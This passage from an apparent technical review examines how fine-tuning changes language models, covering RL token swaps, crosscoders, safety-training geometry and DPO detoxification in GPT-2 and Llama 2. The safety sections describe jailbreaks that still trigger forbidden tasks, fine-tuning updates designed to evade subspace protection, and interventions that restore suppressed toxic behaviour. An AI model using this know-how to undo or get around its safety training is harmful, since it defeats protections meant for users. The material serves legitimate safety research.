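### Swapping tokens between models

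*Sparse but Critical* compared models only through their outputs, using token swaps that recovered or erased the gain from reinforcement fine-tuning. It swapped a token wherever the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token distributions (the average KL divergence of the two from their midpoint) exceeded a threshold. After a set number of swaps, the model writing the answer finished it alone, which showed how accuracy depended on the number of swaps.

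The table gives the number of swaps that changed the token for both reinforcement-trained models, the conservative SimpleRL and the stronger DAPO, on two years of the AIME. The brackets show these swaps as a share of the answer.

| Test and model | Pretrained (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Swaps that recover the gain | Swaps that erase it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 8 | 26 | 38 (3.9%) | 29 (5.0%) |
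| AIME 2024, DAPO | 8 | 45 | 280 (7.8%) | 173 (10.1%) |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 5 | 13 | 13 (1.5%) | 31 (4.7%) |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 5 | 32 | 230 (6.5%) | 181 (9.9%) |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the gain doesn't depend on a single token. Reproducing the stronger model took many more swaps, and 280 tokens in an answer is no longer a small number.

The pretrained model already gave most of the crucial tokens a reasonable probability. Where the pretrained and fine-tuned models clearly disagreed, the fine-tuned model's first choice was among the pretrained model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. About 5% of DAPO's choices, and almost none of SimpleRL's, had a probability below 1% in the pretrained model. The team infers that reinforcement learning mostly selects among existing candidates. SFT on the same pretrained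 model changed the probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

A pretrained model can be very unlikely to produce a particular answer even when each token in it is fairly likely. If the model gave each of 38 crucial tokens a 30% chance, it would choose all of them about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Its chance of solving the problem would be far higher, because other sequences can also lead to the right result, so token probabilities alone aren't enough to determine whether the model could already find a solution. Du and colleagues tested this directly with 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement fine-tuning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model from before fine-tuning solved all 29, though the result may be different for competition problems.

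### Evidence for new heads and features

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, report that fine-tuning adds new attention heads to reasoning circuits. Distillation and SFT added many heads that persisted through training, whereas GRPO added a few that appeared and disappeared as the reward changed. About two thirds of the original heads stayed active after distillation.

A "new" head here is one that was already in the network but joined the circuit only after training. Park and colleagues found the circuits by contrasting typical openings of the two models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine", so some of these heads may have more to do with style than with reasoning. Disabling the new heads in a distilled 1.5-billion-weight model lowered its AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-weight version,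 it raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. In a model trained by SFT, disabling about ten new heads often brought scores close to zero. Disabling heads for trivia questions in the smaller distilled model did the same, so such a collapse doesn't show that the heads specialise in reasoning.

Crosscoders search for new features more systematically. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each dictionary entry j has one activation f_j(x) for a given text x, but a separate direction in each model. Leaving out constant terms, the crosscoder approximates the two models' activations as

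$$\mathbf{h}^{\mathrm{base}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{base}},\qquad \mathbf{h}^{\mathrm{chat}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$$

Researchers have usually taken a feature to be new in the chat model if its entry's base direction shrinks to zero length. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this inference can be wrong for two reasons. Both come from the dictionary's sparsity penalty, which is the entry's activation times the combined length of its two directions.

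The penalty can erase a weak feature. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.2 per unit of length. Representing the feature fully in the base model removes a squared error of 0.01 but adds 0.02 to the loss through the penalty, so training sets the base direction to zero even though the base model has the feature.

It can also split a shared feature in two. If a shared entry's direction has length 1 in each model, its total length is 2. A base-only entry and a chat-only entry, each of length 1, have the same total, so training doesn't favor the shared entry. When the feature is split, the chat-only entry looks like a new feature.

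Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Using a standard crosscoder, they found 3,176 entries that appeared to be chat-only, but most failed a check of how well they explained the base model's activations. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only a fixed number of the most active entries and doesn't penalise length directly. A split feature takes up two of these places, so this version favours shared entries. Most of its chat-only entries passed the check, including entries for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and refusals of harmful requests.

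These features affect the model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues took 3,176 of the most chat-specific dictionary entries, added the top half to the base model's activations and fed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of the response, this halved the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output, while adding the bottom half instead reduced it by only 6%. Over whole responses, however, the part of the activations the dictionary did not capture mattered at least as much as the part it captured.

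*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) still describes the length test as noisy, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) evaluates a version that reserves some entries for one model from the start. Even when an entry is correctly identified as chat-only, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different text. About 40% of the chat-only entries in Gemma activate mainly on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Some of these could be old features that now activate on the markers.

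### What counts as the same circuit

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested separately whether fine-tuning changes a circuit's heads, its trigger or its inputs. They studied how models abandon a correct multiple-choice answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these changes of answer, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. Copying the base model's query and output weights for the important heads into the fine-tuned model barely changed its behaviour, so the tendency to switch answers didn't come from fine-tuning's changes to those weights.

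Fine-tuning did change when the models followed hints. The pretrained models often followed hints in plain text, but most rarely did in chat format, only because they could hardly answer questions in that format. Fine-tuning the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a hint, made it follow hints in chat format at least as much as a model trained on 939,000 examples.

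Hints had more influence after the final reinforcement stage than after the preceding DPO stage in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the DPO model and the reinforcement-trained model in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend to the hinted option. For hints that suggest an answer, this moved the hints' influence on each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other model's level. In the final set of controls, swapping six random layers elsewhere moved it less than 30% of the way. They tested these swaps on only one pair of models from each of two training pipelines, with 7 and 8 billion weights.

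The heads that carry the hint were there from pretraining, but the layers that feed them had changed, so whether reinforcement left "the same circuit" in place depends on whether the circuit includes those layers. In the box task, fine-tuning kept the method and added heads to carry it out. In the backtracking experiment, the model learned to respond to a direction that already existed. All three count as reuse, but they have different practical consequences. Someone who inspected only the hint-following heads would have missed the effects of both the 200 examples that brought the habit into chat format and the reinforcement stage that strengthened it.

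## Safety training: is the change small and separable?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests while still helping with ordinary ones. Researchers often describe the resulting weight change as small and separable, where separable means that it occupies its own weights or directions. Developers could protect a separable change while fine-tuning the rest of the model for a new task. A small change isn't necessarily separable, because it can fall on weights that every other task uses. There is reasonable evidence that safety training changes little about how a model processes ordinary requests, but attempts to find a separate place for safety in the weights have mostly failed.

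### An artificial version of refusal

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues studied the first claim in small models trained on artificial data, as some of them had done in the original wrapper experiments. Whether a request is harmful often depends on the combination of task and object. For example, designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle or telling the history of bombs is not.

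Their prompts therefore have two parts. Task tokens name operations that each replace every symbol with another according to a fixed table. Text tokens, generated by a formal grammar, are the input to these operations. Eight of the ten tasks used in safety training count as safe for one kind of text, and only two for the other, so whether the model should refuse depends on both the task and the text.

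The team taught a transformer with about 3 million weights to do every task. They then gave it 10,000 steps of safety training, in which the right response to an unsafe prompt was a repeated, meaningless "null" token. They compared SFT, DPO and unlearning, which here means raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one.

| Method | Learning rate | Safe tasks carried out (%) | Unsafe prompts refused (%) | Accuracy on forbidden tasks (%) |
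|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10⁻⁴ | 99.9 | 99.8 | 51.6 |
| SFT | 10⁻⁵ | 99.7 | 100 | 72.8 |
| DPO | 10⁻⁴ | 98.6 | 99.6 | 11.8 |
| DPO | 10⁻⁵ | 98.7 | 100 | 40.7 |
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁴ | 99.8 | 99.9 | 5.0 |
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁵ | 99.7 | 99.9 | 31.2 |

The last two columns add up to more than 100% in every row, so they must come from different measurements, but the last column suggests that SFT suppressed the forbidden tasks least. None of the methods erased the ability to do them, since every model still performed the forbidden task with more than 92% accuracy on the two most effective kinds of jailbreak.

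### The null-space account

To see how the models recognised unsafe prompts, Jain and colleagues examined the MLP matrices in the last two layers. A two-dimensional example shows the idea. Let the original matrix and its update be

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

W doubles the first input number, and the second has no effect on the output. The input directions that have no effect on a matrix's output form its null space. The second output number of W is always zero. The output directions in which a matrix always gives zero form its left null space.

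Suppose the input to W is (3, 0) for a safe prompt and (3, 4) for an unsafe one. W turns both into (6, 0), so later layers can't use this output to tell them apart. With the update added, the safe prompt still gives (6, 0), but the unsafe one gives (6, 2). Training can then make later layers produce a refusal whenever the second number is large. The update's norm is only a quarter of W's, and the first number is still 6 for both prompts.

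Jain and colleagues say that safety training pushes unsafe inputs into the null space of the weights. In the weights, they measured the left null space, as in the example. The update wrote mostly to output directions that the original matrix hardly used, and it responded strongly to unsafe prompts and almost not at all to safe ones.

Some of the match with unused directions is expected by chance. The first MLP matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so at least 576 output directions are unused, and a random direction would have about 87% of its length among them. Further training on ordinary instructions is a better baseline, and its updates lay less in the unused directions. The pattern also held in the second MLP matrix, which turns 768 numbers back into 192 and so needn't have any unused output directions.

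The update's selective response to unsafe prompts is stronger evidence for a small change, in the sense that the update barely affects safe prompts. This selectivity also explains why jailbreaks work, since successful ones produced activations much like those of safe prompts and the update hardly responded to them. Scaling up the SFT update made the model more resistant to jailbreaks with little loss on safe prompts, but scaling up the DPO and unlearning updates did not bring this benefit.

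### Checks on real chat models

Jain and colleagues looked for the same patterns in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts made of simple task and object pairs. In the chat versions of both models, activations for safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. In Llama-2's chat version, activations had also moved further out of their original directions for unsafe prompts than for safe ones.

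The weight comparison is harder to interpret. Meta released no version of Llama-2 from between instruction training and safety training, so the measured update includes both. The update lay largely in the left null space, but Llama-2's first MLP matrices turn 4,096 numbers into 11,008, so even a random direction would have about 79% of its length in that space. The chat models are therefore better evidence for the clusters than for the null-space account.

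### Searching for a safety subspace

Some methods for protecting safety during fine-tuning assume that safety has its own directions in the weights. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one such method, SafeLoRA, which derives a "safety subspace" from the difference between an aligned model and its base model. If a new update departs too far from that subspace, SafeLoRA projects the update onto it.

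Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They built candidate subspaces from two kinds of update: the difference between the developer's aligned model and the pretrained base model, and the change produced by their own SFT of the base model on safe answers. For each weight matrix, they took the update's strongest output directions as the subspace.

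They then fine-tuned the safe models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update inside the subspace. The subspace held about the same share of the harmful update as of the mathematics update, and no more of either than a random subspace of the same size. A subspace specific to safety should have held more of the harmful update.

The part inside the subspace had a larger effect on behaviour than an equally large part in random directions, but this was true of both updates. The table shows how much of each update's full effect remained when half of the directions were kept. The percentages are calculated from the paper's scores for the developers' aligned models, and "random" is the average for its two kinds of random subspace.

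| Model | Mathematics gain, top half (%) | Mathematics gain, random half (%) | Harmfulness increase, top half (%) | Harmfulness increase, random half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52 | 41 | 56 | 44 |
| Llama-2 7B | 60 | 50 | 52 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57 | 43 | 69 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 27 | 49 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 7 | 44 | 25 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify any kind of learning and are not specific to safety. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that the directions amplify harmfulness and mathematics learning equally. In four of the five models, their advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness than for mathematics, and in Llama-2 7B it was nearly three times as large. This is only a hint that the subspace has a special connection with safety, because the mathematics gains are so small that rounding alone could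 shift some of these percentages by ten points.

Ponkshe and colleagues found no such hint in a test closer to practical use. They trained models on a mixture of both kinds of data and removed the candidate subspace from the update. Mathematics accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. General knowledge scores stayed stable in the two models they checked, so broad damage doesn't explain the results.

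Their own safety training is a weaker test because it didn't make the models very safe. On a scale from 1 to 5, it lowered Llama-2 7B's harmfulness from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas Meta's chat version scored 1.74. They also repeated the weight experiments on a small Llama model that they had safety-trained only with DPO and found the same overall pattern.

### Overlapping directions can still be distinguishable

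A safety subspace could also lie outside the strongest directions of the alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of the updates from alignment, harmful and mathematics training. Alignment and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so their updates should overlap if they share a safety subspace. These two updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but their overlap was never the largest of the three pairs.

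This comparison could miss a small shared subspace. Suppose two updates each have 500 main directions and overlap 10% by chance. If they also shared ten directions exactly, the overlap would rise only to about 12%. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the comparison with fewer, stronger directions, but this helps only if the shared directions are among the strongest.

They found no separate subspace in the activations either. Two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics prompts. This result is compatible with the clusters that Jain and colleagues found. If a model represents safe prompts near +1 and unsafe ones near −1 on the same axis, the two groups overlap completely because they span the same line, but a simple classifier can still separate them perfectly.

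### Sensitivity and storage

Earlier research found that safety depends disproportionately on a few percent of a model's weights or ranks. That can be true even if safety has no subspace of its own, because a behaviour can be sensitive to a few weights without being stored only in them.

Suppose a model refuses when the following number exceeds a threshold:

$$r = a\,(h_1+h_2+\dots+h_{1000})$$

Here a is a single weight, and thousands of other weights compute the signals h from the prompt. Refusals are very sensitive to a, but all the information about which requests are harmful is in the weights that compute h. Many of those weights probably serve ordinary tasks too, since a model also has to understand a request to help with it.

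Ponkshe and colleagues make a similar distinction about steering directions. A direction that controls refusals in one version of a model may not be specific to safety, and it may stop controlling refusals after further training.

### Whether developers can isolate or protect the relevant weights

If a small set of weights alone stored safety, methods for locating it should find the same set whichever collection of harmful prompts they use. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with ten prompt collections and four published methods for locating safety-relevant weights, neurons or layers. They measured overlap as the number of items found with all ten collections divided by the number found with at least one. For the two methods that score individual weights, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72, and it fell to between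 0.15 and 0.37 after they excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions. They could not reproduce the method that selects whole layers.

Li and colleagues call this overlap low to moderate and conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. But the overlap is far above chance. Ten random sets of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, whereas one method's top 1% in Llama-2 7B gave an overlap of 0.29, or 0.18 without the shared weights. This looks more like a stable core of weights with an uncertain boundary than no region at all, a possibility Li and colleagues also raise.

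Freezing the identified weights has given conflicting results. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which it preserved safety during later fine-tuning and one in which it didn't. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) also notes that freezing safety-critical neurons doesn't generally prevent the loss of safety. Li and colleagues suggest that other neurons may take over. The formula above allows a simpler explanation, which is that training can change the signals *a* multiplies even if *a* stays fixed.

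Copying weights between models provides some evidence of localisation. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into their base versions. Copying MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal of malicious prompts as copying attention weights. But copying additional MLP blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so the blocks don't contribute to safety independently. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes other work that used localisation to extend safety to languages with little training data. That work shows that changing a few weights can be enough to improve safety, but it doesn't show that safety is stored in those weights.

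Methods that protect a whole subspace work best when the new training data are harmless. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning with one such method, SaLoRA, compared with 95% after ordinary LoRA. When the data included harmful examples, SaLoRA gave only limited protection. *CSULoRA* (2026) introduces another such method and acknowledges that its subspace is only a proxy and may include learning unrelated to safety. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that projection onto such a subspace protected refusals better than shrinking the updates when the updates were ordinary, but no better when they were designed to evade the projection.

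Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theoretical reason why protection might fail even if safety is sensitive to only a few directions. For a small update Δθ, they approximate the loss of safety as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

where F measures how strongly each direction affects the model's probabilities for safe answers. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task may begin at right angles to the sensitive directions, but the curvature of its loss can bend the path towards them. Early in training, movement along them then grows with the square of training time, and the loss of safety with the fourth power. Doubling the length of a short run would multiply the damage by 16.

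The theorem applies only if the curvature points towards the sensitive directions, which Springer and colleagues could not measure because it takes too much computation. The theorem also does not rule out a defence that removes the same sensitive directions from every training step, since total movement along them would then be zero. Such a defence could still fail if the sensitive directions changed during training.

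*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves a model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupts the late MLP layers that turn it into a refusal.

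## DPO and toxicity in GPT-2: toxic vectors remain but are not triggered

Preference fine-tuning can suppress toxic language while the model keeps the representation behind it. Models can lose refusals in much the same way, though in that case the loss is a failure. Lee and colleagues found that DPO cut the toxicity of outputs from GPT-2 medium, a pretrained model with 355 million weights, by more than half but barely changed the neurons that promote insults and swear words. Those neurons became less active because the vectors reaching them had shifted.

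### Finding the toxic value vectors

The search began with the linear probe described earlier, which takes as input the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all the tokens of a comment. The probe's weights form a vector of 1,024 numbers, which is the direction it uses to separate toxic from non-toxic comments. The paper doesn't give the share of comments that are toxic, so it is unclear how much better the probe's 94% accuracy is than always choosing the more common label.

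Lee and colleagues then compared this direction with the value vectors of all 98,304 MLP neurons in the model, and kept the 128 with the highest cosine similarity. To find out what these neurons do, they calculated which tokens each value vector promotes. When neuron i adds its value vector to the residual stream, it multiplies the unscaled probability of token w by

$$\exp\left(m_i\,\mathbf{e}_w\cdot\mathbf{v}_i\right)$$

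where **e**_w is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it in the model. If the dot product is 2 and the activation m_i is 0.5, the factor is about 2.7. One neuron in layer 19 mostly promotes swear words, and one in layer 12 promotes words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". A singular value decomposition of the 128 vectors gave a few main directions that they share.

The team tested whether these directions affect what the model writes by subtracting a multiple of each one from the last layer's residual stream during generation. They used 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen because they elicit extremely toxic text. Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, scored the outputs from 0 to 1. The team also measured perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better) on Wikipedia text. They chose the size of each subtraction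 to bring perplexity close to the DPO model's.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 medium | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Minus the probe direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Minus one value vector from layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Minus the main shared direction | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Subtracting the probe direction achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity without any training. This confirms that the direction affects the output, but some effect was almost inevitable, since subtracting a vector that promotes swear words makes them less likely. The result doesn't show how much of GPT-2's ordinary toxicity comes from these neurons, and the comparison doesn't include subtracting a random direction of the same size.

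### The preference pairs

For DPO, the team needed pairs of answers that differed in toxicity. Each prompt was a sentence from Wikipedia. The preferred answer was GPT-2's own continuation, with the most probable token chosen at every step. They generated the rejected answer with PPLM, a method that steers a model as it writes by shifting its activations towards the attribute a classifier detects, and used the toxicity probe as the classifier.

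They generated 24,576 pairs but stopped training when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved. This happened after about 6,000 pairs according to the first version of the paper, and about 6,700 according to the later version. With four pairs per batch, that is roughly 1,500 to 1,700 updates. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶.

GPT-2 already gave the preferred answers a high probability, so it had little to learn from them beyond avoiding the rejected ones. The rejected answers were generated by pushing the model along the probe direction, so the choice of data partly explains why DPO would move the model the other way. That choice did not guarantee that the effect would extend beyond the neutral Wikipedia prompts used in training, but toxicity fell on prompts chosen to provoke it.

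DPO did little harm to the model's general ability. Perplexity rose by about 7.5%, and word overlap with the real continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences hardly changed. Some individual predictions also changed only slightly. After "So I'm starting to think she's full of", the pretrained model's most likely next word was a swear word. The DPO model's most likely word was "it", but the swear word still ranked third.

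### How the toxic neurons became less active

DPO barely changed the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons, or any other parameter in the model. Lee and colleagues report cosine similarities above 0.99 and an average norm difference below 0.00001. The only exception was the norm difference for the unembedding layer, which turns the final vector into token probabilities. It was below 0.001.

DPO did change the activations. When both models wrote 20 tokens for each of the 1,199 prompts, the most toxic neurons were less active on average in the DPO model. The team also examined 295 prompts that the pretrained model had continued with a particular swear word. They applied the unembedding layer to the residual stream at each layer to see how probable the word was there. The layers that raised its probability the most were all MLPs, and after DPO they raised it far less.

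Since a toxic neuron's key vector **k** had barely changed, Lee and colleagues looked at the incoming vector **x**. They call the difference between the two models' residual streams an offset, **δ**. The neuron's total input after DPO is then

$$\mathbf{k}\cdot(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) = \mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{k}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

Suppose **k**·**x** is 3 and **k**·**δ** is −4, so the total falls from 3 to −1. GPT-2's activation function, GeLU, turns 3 into roughly 3 and −1 into about −0.16. The neuron used to add about three times its toxic value vector to the residual stream. It now subtracts about 0.16 times that vector, even though neither of the neuron's own vectors has changed.

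A plot for layer 19 shows this shift for individual prompts. The residual streams shifted consistently from prompt to prompt, and the shift coincided with lower activation of the layer's most toxic neuron. These findings are more informative than the separation between the two models, which would appear whatever DPO had done because one of the plot's axes is the average difference between them.

### Why value vectors moved against the shift

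The offset at layer 19 has to come from earlier layers, so Lee and colleagues measured how the value vectors in those layers had changed. Unexpectedly, most value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved in the opposite direction to the offset.

This happens because activations can be negative. For a negative input, GeLU returns a small negative number, never below about −0.17, rather than zero. Most neurons are inactive on any given text, so most activations are slightly negative, and a negative activation reverses the value vector's contribution.

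Suppose 1,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training moves each value vector by −0.01 along some direction. Each neuron's contribution along that direction changes by (−0.1) × (−0.01) = +0.001. Together these changes add up to +1, so the residual stream moves along the direction even though every value vector moved against it. These numbers are illustrative, but the real model has about 78,000 neurons before layer 19, so very small changes can add up.

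The sign is less surprising given how training computes updates. The MLP's output is the sum of m_i **v**_i, so the gradient for a value vector is the output's gradient multiplied by m_i. If training pushes the output along **δ**, it moves value vectors along **δ** where the activation m_i is positive and against **δ** where it is negative.

The optimizer may explain why the value vectors of nearly inactive neurons moved so much, though the paper doesn't test this. With plain gradient descent, the value vector of a neuron with an activation of −0.01 would move only 1% as far as that of a neuron with an activation of 1. But the team used RMSProp, which evens out step sizes as Adam does, so both vectors could move about equally far.

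The sign reversal also accounts for only part of the offset. If primes mark values after training, a neuron's contribution changes by

$$m'\mathbf{v}'-m\mathbf{v} = m\,\Delta\mathbf{v} + \Delta m\,\mathbf{v}'$$

The first term comes from the altered value vector and the second from the altered activation. Lee and colleagues explain the first but don't measure the relative size of the two. The attention heads can also contribute to the offset.

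The pattern probably depends on the type of model. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that 87% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium have a negative average activation, compared with about half in three larger, newer models. With an even split, training should move about as many value vectors with the offset as against it.

### Bypass and removal

DPO could have lowered toxicity by removing the toxic value vectors or by bypassing them. Removal means erasing the vectors or changing them so that they promote other words. In a bypass, the vectors stay the same and the model avoids the inputs that activate them. The model's outputs can look identical in both cases, but a bypassed ability is still in the weights and something else may trigger it.

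The nearly unchanged vectors and their lower activations are both consistent with DPO bypassing the toxic vectors. Lee and colleagues also tested this by intervening on a few components that DPO had left untouched, which restored the model's toxicity to 0.458, about the original level. Perplexity stayed near 23.3 instead of returning to its original 21.7, which suggests that the intervention had not simply undone the whole update. Such a small intervention should not have worked if DPO had erased the toxic vectors.

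The test shows that the remaining components are enough to produce toxic text, but not that DPO lowered toxicity mainly by reducing their activation. The same intervention might also raise toxicity in the pretrained model, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. Yang and colleagues, including Lee, later estimated that toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The evidence that toxic vectors survive DPO is therefore stronger than the evidence that DPO works by avoiding them.

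A different training objective can come closer to removing the toxic vectors. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) used the same pairs to train two sizes of GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2B with a method called REPO. In REPO, a small classifier predicts from the model's internal vectors whether each token belongs to a toxic or a non-toxic answer, and the model learns to make the two indistinguishable. REPO changed the activations of the most toxic neurons much more than DPO did, and toxicity returned less readily when the models were trained further. The toxic vectors therefore seem to survive because of DPO's objective, not as an unavoidable result of fine-tuning these models.

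DPO does not reward the model for erasing anything, because its loss depends only on the probabilities of the two answers and is equally low whether the toxic vectors are gone or merely inactive on the training text. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) concludes from the GPT-2 results that alignment can reduce toxic behaviour without fully removing the capability.

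### Gating in Llama 2

Lee and colleagues added experiments on the pretrained Llama 2 7B in the version they published at ICML 2024. DPO lowered the model's toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138 and raised its perplexity from 6.10 to 6.59. Every parameter again kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before DPO. The overlap between the model's output and real Wikipedia continuations fell from 0.227 to 0.194, so DPO degraded this model more than it had degraded GPT-2.

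Llama 2 computes its activations differently. Each neuron multiplies two numbers, both calculated from the incoming vector:

$$m_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_{1,i}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_{2,i}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

The first factor is called the gate because the neuron contributes almost nothing when this factor is near zero. If the gate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the second factor from 2 to 1, the activation drops from 1 to 0.2. In the most toxic neurons of Llama 2, both factors fell after DPO, and Lee and colleagues describe the toxic vectors as "turned off".

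This shows where the activation drops but not why. The weights that compute the gate had barely changed, so either many tiny changes to them added up or the incoming vector had shifted, as in GPT-2. The team did not find the GPT-2 pattern, in which earlier value vectors move against an offset, but that pattern depends on most activations being negative. If Llama 2 resembles the Llama 3.1 model that Yang and colleagues measured, about half of its activations are positive, and an offset could build up without a majority of value vectors moving with or against it. A better test would check whether each value vector moved in the direction predicted by the sign of its activation.

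The evidence for a bypass is also weaker in Llama 2. Attempts to restore the original toxicity of 0.359 raised it only to between 0.217 and 0.244, less than half of the way back. Either something other than the inactive toxic vectors contributed to the reduction, or the intervention reached only some of them.

### A distributed offset or a late wrapper

Like the wrapper experiments of Jain and colleagues, the GPT-2 result shows that an old ability can survive fine-tuning. The change was often localized in late layers in the wrapper experiments but spread over many layers in GPT-2. The two studies also differ in almost every other respect.

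| | Jain and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 million weights, trained on artificial strings | 355 million weights, trained on web text |
| Fine-tuning | SFT, 10,000 steps | DPO, under 2,000 steps |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Target answers | correct counts of a letter | GPT-2's own continuations |
| Search for the change | deleting neurons, probing | comparing weights and activations |

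The difference in method could explain some of the disagreement. Finding 5 to 15 neurons whose deletion brings back an old ability doesn't show that training changed only those neurons, since the rest of the network may have changed slightly too. In GPT-2, acting on a few components was enough to restore toxicity, so a search for small interventions could have made the DPO change look local. A fair comparison would apply both methods to both models.

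*Alignment is Localized* (2025) gives a third account, in which the effect of preference training is concentrated in the middle of the network. The paper compared a small model before and after preference training, and used a LASSO regression to estimate how much each layer's change in activations contributed to the model's preference for the better answer. Only layer 8 of 16 had a nonzero coefficient. However, LASSO sets the coefficients of weak predictors to exactly zero, and when predictors are closely related, as changes in neighbouring layers usually are, it tends to keep one and drop the others. The paper reports that patching activations also pointed to the middle layers, which is better evidence, but it tested only one pair of models on a small part of a dataset.

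### Whether the KL term explains the difference

Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL divergence term common in preference training explains why their result differs from the wrapper experiments. They think the term discourages large changes to any one weight, so training spreads the change over many weights. Ordinary SFT has no such term, so it can make drastic, local changes. They present this as a conjecture and don't test it.

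KL divergence measures changes in output probabilities, not in weights. A large change to a single layer can leave the outputs on ordinary text almost unchanged, so the penalty is small, while a random change spread over the whole network can raise the penalty a lot. The KL penalty therefore favours changes that have little effect on ordinary text, wherever they are in the network.

DPO's loss also has no separate KL term. DPO is derived from an objective that includes one, but its loss compares the model with the reference model only on the answers in the dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that a DPO-trained model can have infinite KL divergence from its reference when the data don't cover every possible answer.

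Suppose, for example, that a prompt has three possible answers, of which only A and B are in the data. The reference model gives A and B 49.5% each and C 1%. One fine-tuned model gives the three answers 66%, 33% and 1%, and another gives them 2%, 1% and 97%. Both make A twice as probable as B, so they have the same DPO loss. Their KL divergences from the reference model are about 0.06 and 4.3, and the second grows without limit as the reference probability of C approaches zero. Training starts from the reference model, so in practice it may never get close to the second model, but the DPO loss doesn't prevent it. Song and colleagues added an explicit KL penalty, measured on the model's own answers, and the resulting model stayed closer to the reference than one trained with DPO alone.

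The reference model has even less influence early in training. At the first step, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\left(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\right)$$

The reference model doesn't appear in this expression, and β only scales it, an effect that RMSProp largely cancels. The reference starts to matter once the gap between the answers has grown, because the loss then gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. In a run this short, the low learning rate is at least as plausible a reason for the small weight changes.

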